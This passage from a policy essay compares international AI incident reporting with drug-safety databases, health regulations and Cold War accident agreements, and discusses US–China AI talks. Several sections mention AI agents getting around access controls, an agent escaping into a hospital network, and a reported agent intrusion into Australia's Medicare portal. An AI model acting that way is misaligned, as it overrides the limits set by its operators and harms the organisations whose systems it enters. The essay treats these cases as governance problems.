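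AI safety institutes could test an unreleased model in the same way. The developer would sign a letter for each institute, and the testers would compare notes during the work but publish separate conclusions, which would preserve disagreements that a joint report might omit. But drug companies join Project Orbis partly because it can get them into more markets sooner. AI developers can already sell their models in most countries without approval, so institutes would have to offer them something else, such as fewer duplicate tests.

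### A drug that stayed on sale

Some dangers appear only after a product is on the market. Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe defects, such as missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Its West German maker withdrew it in November 1961, after a paediatrician linked it to the defects. But Canada didn't withdraw it until March 1962, and Japan's recall began only that September.

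In 1963 the annual assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked governments to collect reports of serious drug reactions, according to the St Vincent and the Grenadines Pharmacovigilance and Drug Information Centre. Ten countries began sharing their reports in a pilot project in 1968. A centre in Uppsala, Sweden, has kept the resulting database, VigiBase, since 1978, according to New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe (2018). The programme now has more than 170 full and associate members, which together have about 99% of the world's population, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Safety in numbers*.

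One country can take too long to notice a rare side effect, according to the Swedish medical journal Läkartidningen (2011). Suppose a drug seriously harms 1 in 10,000 patients. A country with 20,000 patients taking it would have about two cases, which doctors might attribute to chance. Fifty such countries would have about 100 cases between them.

### How does the database find a signal?

VigiBase doesn't record the people who took a drug without any trouble, so it can't show how often the drug causes harm. Statisticians instead look for disproportionate reporting, which means that a problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Here is an invented database with a million reports:

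| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,998 | 997,002 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,018 | 997,982 | 1,000,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about the new drug and 0.2% of the reports about other drugs, a ratio of 10. The Uppsala centre uses a related measure, the information component (IC), which is more cautious when there are few reports:

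IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

The observed number is 20. If liver failure made up the same share of the new drug's reports as it does of the whole database, the drug would have about 2.02 such reports, which is the expected number. The IC is therefore log₂(20.5 / 2.52), or about 3.0, and its 95% range starts at about 2.3. Statisticians usually treat a combination as worth examining if the range starts above zero, as it does here.

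Suppose instead that there was one report of liver failure and 0.1 were expected. The observed number would again be ten times the expected one, but the IC would be only 1.3 and its range would start at about −2.5, because a single report could easily be due to chance.

Experts use a signal to decide which reports to read, but it doesn't prove that the drug caused the problem. Patients who take a medicine for liver disease, for example, will have more liver failure than other people even if the medicine is harmless. Doctors also don't report most cases. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median underreporting rate of 94%. News about a side effect can cause a sudden rise in reports, and two people may report the same case.

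Reports about one drug can also hide another drug's signal. If the invented database had 18,000 more reports of liver failure, all about an old drug, the expected number for the new drug would rise from about 2 to almost 20, so its 20 actual reports would look normal.

### Could AI incidents produce signals?

Governments could pool reports of AI incidents in the same way. If agents based on one model kept getting around access controls, each country might see only one or two cases and blame a badly designed website. A shared database could show that this problem made up an unusually large share of reports about that model. Developers could improve on the medical system by using their logs to estimate how often a problem occurs.

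But a drug has the same active ingredient for decades, while a developer can change a model without changing its name. Each report would need the date and the exact version, and a new version might replace that one before many reports came in. The method also suits only frequent failures that victims can trace to a product, which rules out many cyber attacks. If an institute finds that a model can take over a power company's network, it shouldn't wait for 20 reports.

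### SARS and the old rules

Governments can't wait for many reports of a contagious disease before warning each other. They share urgent warnings under a treaty, the International Health Regulations, which in 2003 required them to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

SARS, a new lung disease, appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. The regulations didn't require China to report it, and China first gave the WHO official figures on 11 February 2003, after rumours had spread abroad. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, where he infected other guests. They carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 before health workers contained it in July.

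### Four questions and 24 hours

Governments rewrote the regulations in 2005, and the new version took effect in 2007. A health ministry no longer has to know what a disease is before reporting it. It must assess an urgent event within 48 hours by asking four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
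4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two of the answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must always report smallpox, SARS, wild polio and new types of human influenza.

The WHO can also use unofficial reports, such as news stories. It asks the government concerned to verify them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government won't cooperate and the danger justifies it, the WHO can tell other countries what it knows.

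The WHO must send governments, in confidence, the information they need to protect themselves. But it generally can't pass on the details of a country's own notification until one of several conditions is met, such as confirmed international spread or evidence that local measures are unlikely to work. So a country can report an outbreak early without immediately telling every trading partner.

### COVID-19 and the new rules

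On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a public notice from health officials in Wuhan about cases of unexplained pneumonia. On 1 January, the WHO asked China to verify the information. China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit for replying. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but no full sequence was public until 11 January, when a Shanghai scientist's team released one without official permission.

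The WHO heard about COVID-19 much sooner after the first known cases than it had with SARS. The new regulations may have helped, but faster news and China's own reforms after SARS also helped. The WHO still couldn't enter Wuhan without China's consent or punish China for answering late.

The WHO's advisers disagreed on 22 and 23 January 2020 about whether to declare an international emergency over COVID-19, and the WHO declared one on 30 January. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared it by 22 January. The panel also found that most countries then wasted February by waiting to see what would happen. An earlier declaration would therefore have made little difference where governments ignored it.

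A country can also suffer for reporting quickly. South Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. An AI developer's home government might fear that a quick warning would drive away the company's foreign customers.

### Would the four questions work for AI?

The health regulations are a better model for AI than the nuclear notification convention because they also cover events that are merely unusual and serious. Institutes could ask whether a capability could cause serious harm, whether it exceeded their forecasts, whether foreign attackers could soon obtain it, and whether defenders would need time to prepare. If two answers were yes, they would have to send a warning within 24 hours. Mythos Preview would have met that standard in April 2026 because it exceeded AISI's trend and could attack weakly defended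 networks.

The Network's coordinator could also collect unofficial reports, for example from a developer's employees, and ask the producing country to verify them. The coordinator could require an answer only under a new agreement.

However, hospitals see the patients in an outbreak, while a dangerous AI capability may be known only inside a company. Requiring governments to report within 24 hours wouldn't have shortened OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case, so companies would need a deadline too.

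### Why Indonesia stopped sending viruses

Countries had long sent influenza samples to the WHO's laboratories for free, and companies used them to make vaccines. By early 2007 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. The Indonesian government then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian sample without telling it. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that Indonesians probably couldn't afford such a vaccine, and the country stopped sending samples.

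This was dangerous for everyone, because scientists needed recent samples to see whether the virus was becoming more contagious and whether vaccines still matched it. But rich countries had already reserved much of the world's capacity to make pandemic vaccines, and Indonesia had little to bargain with except its samples.

In 2011 governments adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A vaccine maker that wants virus samples signs a contract with the WHO and chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine or reserving that share for the WHO at an affordable price. Manufacturers that use the WHO's network of influenza laboratories also pay half of the network's running costs. The framework doesn't cover other diseases.

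### The unfinished annex

The WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 that extends this exchange to other pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, donating at least half of that. But governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. They can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

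They missed their first deadline, the assembly of May 2026. The main dispute, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, is over anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developed countries want researchers and companies to have it, but developing countries object that the WHO couldn't then tell which company had used a sequence and owed something in return. A company may no longer need a physical sample, because it can design a vaccine from the sequence alone.

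*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and whether to exclude influenza, which already has its own framework. Ramakrishnan wrote it for Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries. After another round in November, governments said they still aimed to finish the annex for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States stopped negotiating in January 2025 and left the WHO a year later.

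### What could a receiving country withhold?

Indonesia could put pressure on richer countries because it had virus samples they needed. In AI, the countries that produce the models also have most of the findings and many of the best defensive tools, so a country such as Kenya has much less to bargain with.

Kenya can still help with the Network's tests, and its cyber team may see attacks that nobody else has reported. To keep such help coming, the Network could promise early warnings, and support in acting on them, to every member that contributes tests or incident reports. It should send the most urgent warnings to other countries too, because attackers could use unprotected computers there against everyone else.

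## Can rival states exchange this information?

AI safety institutes' exchanges so far leave out China, and the Network has no Chinese member, although Chinese companies develop some of the world's strongest models and let anyone download many of them. If Moonshot AI had discovered something dangerous while training Kimi K3, it could not have told AISI or CAISI through the Network. China has the same problem with American models. If the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal had got into a Shanghai hospital instead, Chinese officials might have taken it for an American attack.

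### What Chinese developers publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), according to The Indian Express, and only nine had one by launch day. SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model, including tests for harmful answers, privacy, resistance to jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities. It did not count a company's general claim that it had tested its model.

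SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for the United States, so this doesn't show that Chinese companies are less open than American ones. Many of the nine companies' 857 releases must have been minor versions, and American companies may not publish results for all of theirs either. Foreign governments have more reason to worry about another of its findings, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

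### Who tests models in China?

Chinese companies may run tests that they don't publish, and the government sees some of the results. China's internet regulator checks chatbots before companies offer them to the public. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, many of them political, and calls for developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A model could pass this test and still be able to take over a company's network, because the questions concern what a chatbot says to its users.

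The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, does work more like AISI's. In July 2025 it published tests of Chinese and foreign models for capabilities such as cyber attack, biological and chemical knowledge, deception and self-replication. It set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable danger, and reported that no model had crossed a red line. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, also tests models and has persuaded 17 companies to sign voluntary safety commitments.

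These two bodies and several universities belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. When it began in February 2025, its main job was to represent its members abroad. A foreign institute can therefore find Chinese scientists who understand its tests, but it is less clear which of them could receive an urgent warning and get a company to act on it.

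### One channel, two names

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, and they announced more details after meeting in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
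| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". The White House said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed to use the term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese statement doesn't use it. The difference in names probably matters less than the fact that neither statement defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

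Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare incident would meet Triolo's criterion but probably not Chan's. Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

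It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel.

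Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no separate session of the dialogue. The governments might count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, but it could hardly have replaced a meeting between people who test models.

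### What can rivals safely work on together?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of such work:

1. It could advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities.
2. It could help a rival catch up with the leader.
3. It could expose other national secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid.
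4. It could give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a secret way into shared software.

They then rate four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Ways to verify claims | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
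| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the safest because they mostly record what both sides already know, though a rival could still push for a standard that suits its own companies. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The two governments can agree in advance what they will reveal, as members of the Open Skies Treaty did when they let one another's aircraft photograph their territory with cameras of a fixed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre might still notice how its owner protects it.

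Infrastructure is riskier because a rival could use shared computers to develop something harmful. For evaluations, Bucknall and colleagues worry most about revealing elicitation techniques and specialist knowledge of weapons or cyber attacks. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as an elicitation technique, a way to get better answers, and developers later built it into some of their products. A rival that learns a new technique from a test could build it into its own products too.

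These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the paper doesn't weigh them against the benefits of cooperation or recommend that governments avoid the riskier areas altogether. Sharing software for testing models, such as AISI's Inspect, or a test of whether a model invents facts reveals few secrets.

### A warning, a protocol and a result

The same four risks can help a government decide what to send through the US–China channel.

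If an American company's agent escaped and entered a Chinese hospital's network, an **incident warning** could give the time, the internet addresses the agent used and a way to stop it. None of this would help a Chinese developer build a better model. The warning would reveal that the agent could break into the hospital, but the hospital's own records might reveal that anyway. The main danger is that somebody might exploit the same weakness before the hospital repairs it, so the warning should go to a few named officials.

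A **test protocol** could include instructions to record the model's version, the token limit and whether the safeguards were on. The Network has already published such advice, so sending it to Beijing would reveal almost nothing new. The risk would rise if the protocol also included the prompts and tools that worked best.

A **capability result** is much more sensitive. If a rival learned that a developer's unreleased model had taken over a simulated power company in 7 of 10 attempts, it would know how far ahead the developer is and whether the model is worth stealing. The test may also draw on knowledge of real power companies' defences. Thurnherr would withhold such a result even from most of the Network before the model's release, so there is little case for sending it to a rival.

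China can't hide the capabilities of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 from anyone who downloads it. Rival institutes could compare their results for the same open-weight model and repeat each other's tests.

### Notices about nuclear accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. On 30 September 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately about:

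- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war;
- unidentified objects on their missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk.

They also promised to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond their own territory in the other country's direction. If a weapon was involved in an accident, the country that owned it had to try to make it harmless. The two governments would send urgent messages over the hotline they had opened in 1963. Neither had to say how many weapons it had or how they worked.

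There is little public evidence that the duty to report accidents and false alarms worked. On 9 November 1979, a training program made American computers show a large Soviet missile attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to President Carter within days. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that the United States had launched missiles, and the Soviet Union never disclosed this. Both events arguably fell under the agreement, but the public record contains no notice from either government. A government might comply in secret, but Brezhnev's complaint doesn't suggest that Washington had kept him well informed.

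The advance notice of launches lasted better. In 1988 the two countries agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, but said that year that it would keep giving notice of launches. A launch notice is easier to send than a report of a false alarm, because it embarrasses nobody and the other side would detect the launch anyway.

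### Incidents at sea

American and Soviet warships often harassed each other in the 1960s. In May 1967 Soviet ships collided with the American destroyer Walker on two consecutive days. The two navies wanted to stop such incidents before somebody opened fire, and on 25 May 1972 their governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement.

The agreement required ships to keep clear of one another and follow the international rules against collisions. It banned them from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each country had to announce dangerous activities on the high seas, normally three to five days ahead, and report collisions and other incidents through naval attachés, the officers who represent a navy at an embassy. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review the incidents. The agreement didn't limit the number of ships or require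 either country to reveal its ships' capabilities.

The navies used this agreement regularly, and serious incidents became less common, although better relations in the 1970s probably helped too. But in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The agreement covered the high seas, but the Soviet Union claimed these waters as its own.

When ships from two navies collide, both crews see it, so neither navy can pretend it didn't happen. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 each took place inside one country's computers. An AI agent's break-in at a foreign hospital is more like a collision, because the hospital can keep its own records. If a developer only discovered that its model could do this, its government would find it much easier to keep the discovery quiet, as with a false alarm.

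The annual meetings also gave officers practice in talking to each other when nothing was wrong. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need the same habit for AI. The two countries already have military hotlines, but in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

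### Is it wise to tell a rival anything?

A government that reports an escaped agent reveals something about what its companies can build and how badly they control it. The recipient could lie in return, for example by calling a deliberate cyber attack an accident or sending false warnings to keep the other side's experts busy. A channel might also make officials complacent if they mistake a rival's silence for safety. These are serious objections to exchanging capability results, especially while the United States is trying to keep its lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

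These objections are weaker against a minimal warning channel, which needs a few technical staff, translators and an agreed list of contacts. The sender decides what a warning includes, and much of that would describe events the victim could detect anyway. A country that mistakes a runaway agent for an attack may retaliate, so a government has reason to send a warning even if it doesn't trust its rival.

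Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the current relationship allows, VOA reported. If he is right, a narrow channel is more likely than Chinese membership in the Network, whose American member wants it to "counter authoritarian influence".

### When is an unverified report useful?

A recipient doesn't need to believe a rival's warning to benefit from it. Let p be the probability that the warning is true, L the loss that a precaution would prevent and C the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth taking if

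p × L > C, or p > C/L.

Suppose Beijing warns Washington that an agent is attacking a particular program in American hospitals. The attack would cost the hospitals $10 million. If they could stop it by checking their records, at a cost of $100,000, checking would be worthwhile if the warning had more than a 1% chance of being true. If they had to shut their networks for a week, at a cost of $4 million, the chance would need to be above 40%. The best warnings are therefore specific enough to check cheaply, as OpenAI's report to Services Australia was.

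The calculation changes if the sender wants the recipient to take the precaution. A rival might send a warning to get hospitals to disconnect their systems, or offer a "repair" that contains malicious software. Hospitals should get repairs only from the program's maker. After several false alarms, officials should lower their estimate of p.

An unverified reassurance is worth much less than an unverified warning. If a government's AI agent carried out a cyber attack, the government would say "it was an accident" whether or not this was true, so the statement alone is poor evidence. The government can make it more credible by shutting the agent down and handing over records that the victim can compare with its own. A country told "our new model can't attack power companies" has no records of its own to compare. If it relaxed its defences because of such a claim, it would be relying on a rival's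 honesty to keep its power supply safe.
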